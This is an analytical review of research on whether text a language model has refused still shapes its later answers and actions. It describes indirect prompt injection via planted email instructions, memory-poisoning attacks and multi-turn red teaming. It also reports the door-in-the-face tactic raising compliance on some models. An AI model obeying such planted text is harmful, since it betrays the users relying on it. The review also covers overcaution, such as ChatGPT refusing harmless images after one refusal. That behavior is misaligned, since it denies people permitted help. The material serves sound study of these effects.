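# Whether Text That a Language Model Refuses Still Influences Its Later Behavior

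## What would it mean for refused text to have an influence?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, regularly refuse to do what a piece of text asks. The text may be a user's own request, such as one for a working phishing email. It may also be a command that a stranger has planted in a web page or an email, hoping that an assistant reading it for someone else will obey. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. In both cases the model has to read the text to refuse it, and in most systems the text then stays where the model will read it again. A refusal rate measures how often the model refuses, but not whether the refused text changes what the model later writes, recommends or does.

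### Why the text is still there

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes each token from all the text before it, which is called the context. In a chat, the context contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and any documents or search results added to the conversation. The model retains nothing between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the full conversation with every request. With an option now in beta, Anthropic's servers store the conversation instead, but the model still receives the same history.

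Suppose a user asks for something at turn three and the model refuses. At turn four, the model's input contains the request, the refusal and the new question. The model still processes the request despite having refused it, unless software deletes or rewrites turn three.

The interface lets developers write the earlier assistant messages in a conversation themselves. An experimenter can therefore take a real conversation, replace the model's refusal with a bland sentence, and see what the model does next.

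### Refusals and their look-alikes

Strictly speaking, a refusal is a reply in which the model itself declines to carry out a request in a piece of text. Several other outcomes look much the same in a log but leave different content in the context.

A provider block comes from a filter separate from the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three ways a request to Claude can fail: a classifier (a program trained to spot prohibited content) cuts the reply off, a validation check rejects the input with an error code, or the model writes a reply that declines. The interface labels the classifier's intervention a "refusal", while the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. After a classifier block, developers have to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the history, because otherwise the blocks continue. So blocked text normally leaves the conversation,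 while text the model refused normally stays. If a developer skips the reset, further blocks occur because the filter is checking the same text again, so they are not evidence that the model's own behavior has changed.

A model can also ignore an instruction without saying so. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attempts to plant false memories in AI assistants, distinguishes refusing from ignoring when it classifies failed attacks. An assistant has "refused" if it explicitly rejects or disclaims the planted request, and "ignored" it if the reply omits the request or mentions it in passing without accepting it. Another label covers replies that accept the request although nothing is saved to memory. When a model silently ignores planted text, the text stays in the context with no refusal after it, and an observer cannot be sure whether the model rejected the instruction or failed to register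 it.

A reply can also comply partially. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, grade replies by what they deliver, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the content anyway, or agree and then fail to supply it. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%, a safety filter blocked another 2%, and the remaining 77% of replies did not deliver what the user had asked for. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses a finer scale, with a separate grade for a safer substitute that the assistant chose itself, and it flags replies that began to give the substance before declining. The flag is useful for studying influence because, if a model gives half a recipe before refusing, that half stays in the context and may be the source of a later effect.

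For agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, it also matters what the model refused. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, distinguishes refusing the user's legitimate task from rejecting a planted instruction while carrying on with useful work. An agent may read a fake business rule in a document, treat it as real, and stop. This looks like a cautious refusal but may be the disruption the attacker wanted.

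### A definition

Influence is a difference between matched runs. Let *Y* be any later outcome that an observer can record: the model answers the next question, picks a certain supplier, sends an email. Then

$$\text{influence} = P(Y \mid \text{context with the text}) - P(Y \mid \text{same context with neutral text})$$

The runs with neutral text, or with the text absent, are the control runs. A positive value means that the text made *Y* more likely, and a negative value means that it made *Y* less likely. The definition uses probabilities because a model can respond differently to an identical context, so a single pair of runs proves very little. Outcomes vary even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model always choose its most probable token. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) edited conversation histories and classed each edit as improving, worsening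 or not changing the model's final answer. When they reran 60 selected edits twice more at temperature zero, only 43 stayed in the same class all three times.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, used a very simple version of the matched-run idea. He took 180 real conversations and had a model answer the last user message twice, once with all the earlier turns and once without them. A second model judged whether the two answers differed in a way that could change what the user does. After weighting to represent the full pool of conversations, they did in 44.7% of cases, and in 14.4% of cases the difference was whether the model asked for clarification or refused. The 44.7% is probably somewhat too high an estimate of the earlier turns' effect, because each condition got only one sampled answer per conversation, and some pairs would have differed even if the model had read the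 same context twice.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) define influence more narrowly. They give a model a question along with information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's guess. If the model gives that answer, they withhold the information and ask the question four more times. They count the information as influential if the model repeats the answer at most once, and as not influential if it repeats the answer three or more times. Under this rule, information that pushes the model away from the suggested answer never counts as influential. The rule is reasonable for their purpose of finding out whether models credit their sources, but it is too narrow for refused text, where a push in the opposite direction is one of the main possibilities.

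Their results also show that we can't rely on asking a model whether a text influenced it. Nine of the eleven leading models they tested acknowledged a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed the answer.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A purchasing assistant reads offers from three suppliers and writes a summary for its user, who then asks which supplier to choose. One supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to send that supplier its rivals' prices. In all of 1,000 runs, the assistant mentions the instruction in its summary, refuses to follow it, and sends nothing. It then recommends that supplier in 48% of the runs. In another 1,000 runs, identical except that a harmless sentence about office hours replaces the hidden instruction, it recommends the supplier 60% of the time.

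The agent never complies with the command. The influence on the recommendation is 0.48 − 0.60 = −0.12, a shift of 12 percentage points (pp) against the supplier. An evaluation that reports only the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent carries out the injected goal, would show 0% and miss this effect. The command was about leaking prices, but the shift was in an unrelated purchasing decision.

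### Two paths, and what survives deletion

The hidden line can influence the recommendation directly, since it is still in the context when the model writes its advice. It can also affect the recommendation through the model's refusal, which says that this supplier's email contains a suspicious command and is in the context too.

There is decent evidence that a model's own words influence what it does next. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models tend to rely too heavily on their past replies, so that errors, inventions and quirks of style spread into later turns. Li and colleagues tested this with 2,973 conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit. They replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to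 1, but many individual results changed. Among tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The replies in those conversations were ordinary attempts at a task rather than refusals. For refusals in particular, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) offers a related explanation: a model may keep to the policy that its own refusal has just asserted, and comply with requests that fall outside it.

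An experimenter can separate the paths by adding a third batch of runs. Write *T* for the refused text and *N* for its neutral replacement, *R* for a reply containing the refusal and *A* for an ordinary reply without one. Then

$$P(Y \mid T,R) - P(Y \mid N,A) = \big[P(Y \mid T,R) - P(Y \mid T,A)\big] + \big[P(Y \mid T,A) - P(Y \mid N,A)\big]$$

The first bracket on the right side of the equation is the effect that runs through the refusal, and the second is the direct effect. In the supplier example, suppose the third batch keeps the hidden line but uses a summary that never mentions it, and the assistant recommends the supplier 57% of the time. Then 9 of the 12 points run through the refusal and 3 come directly from the line. These shares can change if the swaps are made in the other order, because a refusal may only make sense next to the thing it refuses, so the two effects can interact.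 The choice of *A* also needs care, because "Acknowledged" is a bland reply to a half-specified maths problem but reads like consent after a request for something harmful.

Deleting the refused text closes the direct path and may leave a good deal behind:

- **The reply.** A refusal often names what it refuses. If software strips the hidden line from the email but keeps the assistant's summary, the model still reads that the supplier tried something.
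- **Stored memory.** Some assistants keep notes that outlive a conversation. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory saved from it. OpenAI also keeps "safety summaries", which OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a separate model and kept for a limited time.
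- **Later training.** On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left that setting on. By default it does not train on content from business and enterprise accounts.

Influence through training would instead change the model's weights, the learned numbers that are the same for every user. Comparing two contexts could not detect this influence, because the altered model would produce both sets of runs.

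### Inside the model and outside it

Some research on this question examines a model's behavior, and some examines its activations, the numbers the network computes for each token as it reads and writes. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads from and adds to a running sum called the residual stream. Researchers mostly study activations with probes and patching. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from activations, such as whether the context contains a planted command. Patching means copying activations from one run into another and checking whether the output changes.

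A researcher could use these tools to establish any of three claims, which are easy to confuse: that the refused text can be read from the activations, that those activations affect the output, or that the model's behavior changes. A probe that detects the hidden line with 99% accuracy shows only that the information is available at that point in the network, which is expected when the line is still in the context. Patching can show that a set of activations is able to change the output. Only matched runs show that the recommendation itself changes.

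If behavior differs between matched runs, then some activations carried the difference, because text can affect the output only through activations. But a difference in activations does not imply a difference in behavior. A network can contain information it does not use, and an internal change can shift the probabilities of a few tokens without altering any outcome that matters.

Li and colleagues show how hard it is to connect the claims even with full access to a model. In Qwen3-14B, an open-weights model, they replaced single earlier replies and compared the residual stream at later points of the conversation. When the comparison balanced the types of task, replacements that improved the final answer changed the stream more than replacements that made no difference, but the sign flipped when all tasks were pooled. They then patched the original state back in to see whether the improvement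 would go away. On one task, writing text from data tables, the effects of patching at each layer correlated moderately (0.456) across two separate sets of conversations, but in the newer set the confidence intervals for the layers they had picked in advance included zero. They call the result consistent with a link but don't claim that the effect travels through that state. This seems right, because overwriting a state shows what it can do to the output, and the original effect may have taken another route.

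Reasoning traces and tool calls are two further kinds of evidence that lie between the network and the final answer. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that many models write before they answer. It may mention the refused text, but neither a mention nor its absence settles whether the text had an influence. The trace can also differ from the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained to acknowledge outside influence in its reasoning did so with an accuracy of 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50, which is chance, in its final answer. A tool call is a structured command that a model uses to act, such as by sending an email or querying a database. Tool calls should be examined separately because they affect the world regardless of what the model writes alongside them.

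### Influence that people want

Text must influence a model for the model to refuse it. The refusal is a difference between runs with the text and runs without it, so zero influence cannot be the goal.

Developers also want some of the effect to last. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, contrasts a user who asks how to whittle a knife with one who wants to know so that he can kill his sister. Claude should refuse the second user and may stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user claims to be joking or changes the subject. Similarly, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them but should take into account that the email contains them. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to let earlier signs of harmful intent change how it answers a later request that would look innocent alone. In OpenAI's internal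 tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. All of these effects count as influence under the definition above.

Whether the 12-point drop in the supplier example is a fault depends partly on who wrote the hidden line. If the supplier wrote it, a buyer has good reason to trust the supplier less, and a careful human purchaser might drop the offer entirely. If a rival slipped it into the email, the drop harms an innocent supplier, and the attacker benefits even though the assistant refused every time. A reasonable test is whether the refused text is evidence that bears on the later decision, and whether the size of the shift fits the strength of that evidence. A model that refuses a request about weapons and then gives worse help with a spreadsheet fails this test.

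### Grades of evidence

Few experiments address refused text directly, and much of what researchers know comes from neighboring situations. The findings fall into three grades.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which the model itself declines a request, its refusal stays in the context, and the researcher compares its later answers with matched runs. Jordan ran an experiment of this kind on nine models. Each model received a large request designed to draw a refusal, then a smaller request, with its own reply to the first kept in the conversation. Jordan compared the answers with those given when the same small request came with no prior conversation, after a harmless question, or after a refusal on an unrelated topic. When screening other requests for the study, Jordan logged provider blocks separately.

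The next case is a resisted injection, in which an agent reads a planted instruction but does not carry out its goal. The setting is realistic and the stakes are clear, but it is often unclear why the injection failed. According to *INFUSE*, an agent's task may stop because the agent recognized the attack, because it lacked the necessary privileges or tools, or because the software environment crashed. Only the first is close to a refusal, so a study that groups all three together is partly measuring what happens after failures that involved no refusal.

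The weakest grade is disregarded or irrelevant text, which covers passages that a researcher told the model to ignore and stray words or numbers with no bearing on the task. The model refuses nothing in these experiments, but they are easy to run with tight controls, and they do test whether a model can set aside something it has read. The studies of ordinary conversation history by Tannenbaum and by Li and colleagues also belong here, since neither isolates a refusal. An effect found at this level makes an effect after real refusals more plausible, but it is a poor guide to the size of that effect, and the two may even go in opposite directions, because developers train models specifically to handle harmful requests but not stray numbers.

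## Does refusing one request change the answer to the next?

The most direct test is Jordan's experiment, which is modeled on the door-in-the-face technique from social psychology. A person asks for something large, is turned down, and then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. In the 1975 field experiment that introduced the technique, 50.0% of people agreed to a small request after turning down a large one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the small one. Later reviews found a reliable but much weaker effect. Users of language models often do something similar, since asking for less is a natural response to a refusal.

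### One small request, four conversations

Each of the 60 small requests asks for one unflattering opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The larger version of that request demands a ranking of every agency, a declaration that the ranking is objectively correct, and a statement that anyone who disagrees is a fool or brainwashed. Jordan gave each model the small request in four ways: alone, after its larger version, after a benign question on the same topic (such as what services advertising agencies offer), and after the larger version of a request on a different topic. The small request always came last, in the same words.

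Each item was run ten times per condition on each of nine models, giving 600 conversations per model and condition. Two judge models, neither from the company whose model was being tested, labelled each final reply without seeing the earlier turns. A reply counted as compliant only if both judges labelled it compliant, so disagreements and partial answers counted as noncompliant. In a hand check of 100 other replies, the judges agreed with each other on 89, and the human label matched theirs on 81 of those.

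| Model | Asked alone (%) | After an answered benign question (%) | After the larger version (%) | Larger version minus alone, pp (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 | +36.5 (28.2 to 45.0) |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 | +25.8 (17.2 to 35.0) |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 | +16.7 (8.2 to 25.7) |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 | +13.7 (4.8 to 22.7) |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 | +5.2 (−1.8 to 12.5) |
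| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 | −2.2 (−6.0 to 1.7) |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | −15.5 (−22.7 to −8.3) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 | −16.0 (−25.3 to −6.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −23.0 (−31.5 to −15.2) |

Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed to the small request about equally often when it came alone. When it followed the larger version, Opus 5 agreed more than twice as often as before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never agreed. The choice of questions can't explain this difference, because both models received the same 60 questions, and on 29 of them Opus 5 agreed more often while Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed less often. Capability doesn't explain it either. Agreement rises less for the newer Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.5, and it falls for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 as well as for the largest models from OpenAI and Google.

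The Opus 5 figure comes from runs in which the model clearly refused the larger request only 57.5% of the time. In others it supplied part or all of the ranking, and once a model has ranked every airline, naming the worst one is a small step. Among the runs with a clear refusal, the gain is 33.7 pp if every item counts equally and 27.0 pp if every run does. Most of the effect therefore remains, but selecting runs by what the model did in them can bias the estimate, and observational data are even more exposed to this problem.

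### The refusal or just the earlier turn?

When a user retreats from a refused request, the model has just refused something, and the new request is also a milder version of what it refused. The unrelated refusal separates the two. Jordan reports this comparison with its own figures for the other conditions, which differ from those above by a point or two. For Opus 5 they give

$$\underbrace{65.5-27.2}_{\text{total: }+38.3}=\underbrace{(44.0-27.2)}_{\text{unrelated refusal: }+16.8}+\underbrace{(65.5-44.0)}_{\text{retreat: }+21.5}$$

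Refusing a request on another topic makes Opus 5 more willing to answer the next one, and the retreat adds a somewhat larger increase. For Haiku 4.5, the unrelated refusal contributes −30.5 and the retreat +12.3, for a total of −18.2. The next table gives both effects for all nine models, alongside the effect of the answered benign question from the main runs.

| Model | Answered benign question (pp) | Unrelated refusal (pp) | Further effect of the retreat (pp) |
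|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | −18.5 | +16.8 | +21.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | −6.2 | +10.7 | +16.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | −15.6 | −6.5 | +22.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | −3.7 | +0.3 | +14.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | −34.5 | −12.8 | +16.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −10.5 | −11.8 | +8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | −17.8 | −23.8 | +5.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −29.5 | −30.5 | +12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −24.0 | −25.8 | +0.7 |

The retreat helps on every model, significantly so on seven. What differs between models is the response to having refused something unrelated.

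Haiku 4.5's compliance fell by 29.5 percentage points, to 0.3%, after an ordinary question that it answered without difficulty, and it was also 0.3% after an unrelated refusal. The refusal may add nothing to the effect of having any earlier turn, and with compliance this close to zero, an additional drop could not be detected. The result therefore doesn't show that refusing makes Haiku wary. The same applies to Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 mini's compliance fell far more after an answered question than after an unrelated refusal.

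On Opus 5, the two kinds of opening have opposite effects. This is the experiment's best evidence that a refusal itself affects the next answer, but it isn't conclusive. The benign question shared its topic with the small request and the unrelated refusal did not, so the change of subject could explain some of the gap. Testing an unrelated benign question would settle this, and Jordan lists that condition as missing from the design.

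The measured effect of a refused request also depends on the baseline. If influence is measured against neutral text, the control is the benign question that the model answers, and the refused request then raises compliance on all nine models, including Haiku 4.5 (13.8% against 0.3%). Jordan points out that using this control would change the conclusion on five of the nine, and prefers to compare with the small request alone. That is the right comparison for a user deciding whether to open with a big request. But it doesn't show what a refused request adds to a conversation already under way, because it combines the effect of the refusal with the effect of having any earlier exchange. The answered question is also a poor neutral control, because it has a large effect of its own that nobody has explained.

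### What the smaller request asks for

Because few refusals in ordinary use concern unflattering opinions about funeral providers, Jordan ran the same four conditions on six of the models with requests from public refusal benchmarks. Each model was given only requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The gains disappeared. Opus 5 complied 13.3 pp less often after the larger version than when asked directly. With 30 requests and one run per condition, the interval runs from −33.3 to 6.7, so this is weak evidence of a reversal but better evidence that the large gain doesn't carry over. In runs where the model had actually refused the larger version, compliance fell by 16.0 pp for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28.0 pp for Gemini 3 Flash, and both intervals exclude zero.

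In the controls, answering a benign question first did not lower compliance, but an unrelated refusal did on every model with at least 20 requests in the set. For these requests, unlike the opinion questions, the drop seems to come from the refusal rather than from simply having an earlier turn.

Jordan attributes the contrast to what the model is asked to produce. Among the refused benchmark requests that two models classified the same way, about 92% were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. The opinion questions call only for a judgement. Models rewrote 265 of the requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 cases, the model that had sometimes refused the original answered the new version every time. If the rewriting had made no difference, about 29 cases would have had that result by chance.

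That result concerns requests made directly, with no refusal beforehand. The content of a request clearly determines whether a model refuses it, but there is less evidence that content also determines how an earlier refusal affects the model's response. In a further set with one run per condition, making the larger version of a request first raised compliance by 20.5 percentage points when the request asked only for a view or an explanation, and lowered it by 11.7 points when the request asked for usable content. But across 39 harmless requests on five models, the gain was only 6.4 points, with an interval from −4.6 to 17.7.

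Jordan's idea that models keep to their own refusals depends on what each refusal covers. If a model declines to rank every airline because it would only be guessing, it has refused to claim objective knowledge, and it can still offer a single hedged opinion. A refusal to write a phishing kit also covers writing one phishing email. The opinion questions fit this account, since two coding models rated 53 of 60 sample refusals as based on a lack of knowledge and none as based on the request being wrong. But without any moral refusals for comparison, these questions can't test it.

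Scope also doesn't explain why an unrelated refusal makes Opus 5 more willing. Jordan suggests contrast, where a modest request looks reasonable next to an extreme one. The alternative offered in the refusal may also play a role. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its replies to the larger version of the request with an offer to do something else, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5, and small requests already covered by such an offer succeeded far more often. This association disappeared when the analysis controlled for the type of request and whether the model had really refused the larger one. Inserting the same refusal with and without an offer would be a cleaner test.

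The models that become less willing don't seem to have recognized the persuasion tactic, since none of the 5,400 replies that followed the larger version mentions one. This is only suggestive, because Zhou and colleagues found that models often fail to mention what influenced their answers.

### Refusals that the models never made

Researchers can write a refusal into the conversation instead of waiting for a model to refuse, which gives every model the same history. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Request, Different Boundary*. They gave eight models 50 cybersecurity questions from a public forum that were ambiguous because they had dual uses or unclear authorization. Each model saw each question either on its own or after an invented history in which the assistant had twice refused, or twice accepted, the same question. Because the models had not made these decisions themselves,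 the experiment tests the effect of an apparent refusal.

The models complied in 75.3% of 400 cases when asked directly, in 57.8% after the invented refusals, and in 81.0% after the invented acceptances. Refusals hardly affected questions with a plainly legitimate purpose, which the models still answered fully in 397 of 400 cases. The drop in compliance after refusals is consistent with the idea of scope, because an identical request falls entirely within what the assistant refused. It is closer to the result for real refusals on benchmark requests than to the result for opinion questions.

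Conversation also lowered compliance here, even without a planted refusal. In a separate part of the study, covering 75 questions of mixed risk, Yang and colleagues had the user work through a task in steps and then ask for another version. Compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, a drop almost as large as the one after invented refusals. The two drops aren't strictly comparable because the questions and dialogue structure differ. But the experiment with invented refusals had no neutral history of matching length, so its results can't show how much of the drop was due to the refusal itself.

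In a smaller control with histories of matched length, compliance was 41.9% after a refusal and 67.5% after the assistant had accepted an unrelated task. Repetition of the same task therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the refusal may have lowered compliance, the acceptance may have raised it, or both. The rates count blocks by the provider as failures to comply, so its filter may account for part of any difference.

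### Unrelated pictures in ChatGPT

*The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) reports a much larger effect. On a single day in November 2025, DeVilling opened 30 chats in ChatGPT's web interface, which then ran GPT-5.1. In each chat, DeVilling first uploaded a watermarked property photograph and asked ChatGPT to remove the text. After ChatGPT refused, DeVilling asked for a new picture of the room that didn't copy the original, and ChatGPT refused again. DeVilling then asked for four unrelated pictures, of a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup, and finally for a Python function to calculate mortgage payments.

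ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 unrelated picture requests. In ten control chats, which began directly with the kitchen picture, it refused none of the 40 picture requests. It wrote the Python function every time in both groups.

The picture requests within a chat aren't independent, because each refusal stayed in the chat and may have contributed to the next. Counting whole chats avoids this problem and changes the result little. ChatGPT refused at least three of the four pictures in all 30 chats with the photograph, and none in any control chat. It refused the kitchen picture, which always came first, in 29 of the 30, so the effect did not depend on earlier refusals of harmless requests.

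The cause is much less certain than the effect. The two groups of chats differ in the photograph, the two disallowed requests and the two refusals, all at once. A picture can also fail at several points in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes three for the image system launched that March: the chat model can decline to call the image tool, classifiers can block the prompt after the call, and a monitor can block the finished picture. A user may see much the same message in each case.

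Several details suggest that a filter, rather than the chat model, was blocking the requests. In earlier trials, ChatGPT sometimes offered to make a clean recreation of the room and then refused once the user accepted, which is easier to explain if one component makes the offer and another blocks it than if a single component does both. In 13 of the 30 chats, ChatGPT told DeVilling that a harmless request had failed because of earlier context. In 16 chats, the user hit rate limits on image generation, which suggests that requests were still reaching the image tool.

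This evidence isn't decisive, because a chat model's explanation of why a picture failed may be only a guess. OpenAI's tests also show that the chat model can be the part of the system that is overcautious. On prompts derived from outside testers, the filters alone correctly allowed 94.1% of permitted requests, but adding the chat model's refusals lowered this to 85.6%.

A filter could block a request for an image of a coffee cup if it checks more than the text of that request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a later version of the product, in which a monitor checks all the text and images that the image tool receives. If ChatGPT was already sending the photograph or the earlier messages with each new request in 2025, a filter would have found the same violation every time. This seems the most likely explanation. If it is correct, the provider's filter was repeatedly blocking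 retained material, and the model's own willingness did not change.

DeVilling considers this possibility and a second one, that the system sets a fixed flag on the whole chat after a violation. Part of the argument for the flag is that refusals did not become rarer over about ten minutes. But the photograph also stays in the chat during that time, so both explanations predict the same result. The timing data also have problems. The counts by time add up to 117 refusals instead of 116, and DeVilling did not record times systematically in the first 20 chats. The four pictures that did get through are hard to reconcile with a fixed flag.

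One user's post on OpenAI's forum, *DALL·E becomes overly sensitive after one blocked image*, describes harmless prompts failing after a single block and then working in a new chat. The post mentions no uploaded photograph, so if the user's recollection is accurate, these failures can occur without one. Two more groups of chats would help separate the effect of the photograph from the effect of the refusal. One would begin with the same photograph and a permitted question about it, and the other with a disallowed picture request and no photograph.

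Evaluations that use text, like those that use pictures, can confuse a filter's refusals with the model's. When Jordan screened 7,664 benchmark prompts on Opus 5, a provider's classifier stopped 794 of them and the model itself refused 790. If an evaluation logged both as refusals, only about half of them would be the model's own.

### Conversations that happened to start with a refusal

Jordan also cites a finding that seems at first to show a very strong protective effect. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues had an attacking model hold five-turn conversations with six target models in seven languages. They counted an attack as successful if any of the target's five replies was unsafe. The target's first reply was a refusal in 29% of conversations, and attacks succeeded in only 6.6% of those, compared with 54.7% of all conversations.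 They attribute the lower rate to the refusal remaining in the context until the end.

The 54.7% includes the conversations that opened with a refusal. Taking them out leaves a success rate of about 74% for the rest, so the gap is even wider than it looks. But nobody assigned the refusals. The targets refused some openings and not others, and the openings they refused were different requests. Write *R* = 1 for a conversation that opened with a refusal and *R* = 0 for one that did not. Let *Y*₁ be the outcome of a conversation with the refusal in it and *Y*₀ the outcome the same conversation would have had with some other first reply. Then

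$$E[Y_1\mid R{=}1]-E[Y_0\mid R{=}0]=\underbrace{E[Y_1-Y_0\mid R{=}1]}_{\text{effect of the refusal}}+\underbrace{E[Y_0\mid R{=}1]-E[Y_0\mid R{=}0]}_{\text{selection}}$$

The data give only the left side of the equation. If the targets refuse blunt requests at the first turn and would keep refusing them regardless of context, the selection term could account for the whole gap.

The selection term is probably large. The targets refused 11.6% of openings written by experienced human testers and 49.2% of those from a public benchmark of direct questions, so refusal depends heavily on the prompt. The scoring also favors conversations that did not open with a refusal. Among English conversations with the four larger targets, 21% were already unsafe at the first reply and 36% by the fifth. More than half of the successes therefore came at the first reply, where a conversation that opened with a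 refusal could hardly score one. And because the attacker read each reply before writing its next message, the later requests differed between the two groups.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 40.6% overall but 8.2% after an opening refusal, so differences between strict and lax targets don't fully explain the pattern. These rates still come from different sets of requests, which could also explain the gap. A fair comparison would send the same follow-ups after an opening that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, or after replacing the refusal with another reply.

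In Jordan's runs, Opus 5 agreed to the smaller request 42.3% of the time after clearly refusing the larger one, compared with 29.3% when asked the same questions with no earlier turn. Without that control, the runs would misleadingly suggest that a refusal makes Opus 5 less willing by more than 50 points, because it agreed at least 97% of the time in the runs where it hadn't clearly refused. In those runs, it had often already given some or all of the ranking.

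## How long does the influence last, and does a reset remove it?

Jordan's smaller request always came directly after the refusal, so that experiment measures influence only one turn later. Little research follows a real refusal beyond the next turn. ChatGPT refused nearly all of DeVilling's unrelated pictures, one after another, but a filter may have been checking the same photograph each time. Most evidence on duration comes from conversations in which researchers counted refusals without controlling them, and from conversations in which a user pressed a false claim and then withdrew it.

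### Refusing and not refusing as two states

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, treat a conversation as a series of moves between two states. At each turn the model either refuses or doesn't, and they count how often each state follows the other. Write *r* for a turn at which the model refuses and *n* for one at which it doesn't. The counts give a transition matrix:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}P(r\mid r) & P(n\mid r)\\ P(r\mid n) & P(n\mid n)\end{pmatrix}$$

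The top row of the matrix covers turns after a refusal, and the bottom row covers turns after a non-refusal. The trace is the sum of the diagonal, P(r | r) + P(n | n), which is the chance that a refusal follows a refusal plus the chance that a non-refusal follows a non-refusal.

Suppose the previous turn makes no difference, and the model refuses with probability *p* whatever it did before. Then P(r | r) = *p* and P(n | n) = 1 − *p*, so the trace is 1 no matter how often the model refuses overall. A trace above 1 means that the model tends to repeat what it just did. And because P(n | n) = 1 − P(r | n),

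$$\text{trace}-1 = P(r\mid r)-P(r\mid n)$$

The excess over 1 is therefore the refusal rate after a refusal minus the refusal rate after a non-refusal.

Simhi and colleagues applied this to three open-weight models, with 100 conversations for each model and dataset. Two of the six datasets contained requests that models often refuse, and the other four tested false factual answers and sycophancy, which is telling users what they seem to want to hear. The mean trace across all six was 1.31. The refusal datasets had the highest values, 1.57 and 1.59, and the false factual answer datasets had the lowest, 1.12 and 1.13. On the first refusal dataset, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% after a non-refusal.

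In a chain of this kind, the gap shrinks by the same factor at every step. A gap of 57 percentage points after one turn becomes 32 after two and 6 after five. The actual decline was a little slower, because turns two and three steps back also helped predict the next one.

These figures don't establish that a refusal has a lasting influence, because they don't compare matched runs. The researchers ordered the questions by similarity to make the conversations coherent, so each question resembled the one before it. Models tend to treat similar requests alike, which could also explain the figures.

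An invented case shows how far this could go. Imagine a model that ignores the conversation completely. It refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 10% of mild ones, there are equal numbers of each, and neighboring requests always belong to the same kind. Then

$$P(r\mid r)=\frac{0.9^2+0.1^2}{0.9+0.1}=0.82$$

By symmetry, P(n | n) is also 0.82, so the trace is 1.64. A model with no carryover can therefore have a higher trace than either of the study's averages for refusal.

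When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the refusal traces fell to 1.09 and 1.04. They conclude that a change of topic removes the carryover. They may be right, but shuffling also separates similar questions, so a model with no carryover would show the same fall if it tended to respond to similar questions in the same way.

A better test is to compare responses to the same questions after a refusal and after a non-refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, the published probabilities from this test add up to traces of about 1.17 and 1.05, or gaps of 17 and 5 points. Even these may be too large as estimates for ordinary requests, because the test used only questions that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The earlier questions also still differed between the two groups. Among all the questions that came up more than once in the main conversations, Llama gave mixed responses to only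 10% and 16%. Because the model always chose its most probable token, the mixed responses suggest that context matters for some questions, but for most, the response seems to depend on the question itself.

Each conversation also opens with a scripted example in which the assistant refuses to answer, so even a model in the "not refusing" state has a refusal in its context. Without a refusal-free control, the matrix can't show how a first refusal affects a conversation.

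For the study's second measure, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the first token of each answer, averaged it separately for refusals and non-refusals, and calculated the angle between the two averages. The angles ranged from 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, compared with 6 to 14 degrees for true and false factual answers. Across models and datasets, angles tended to be larger where traces were larger (a rank correlation of 0.78), and the paper describes the model as geometrically trapped by its history.

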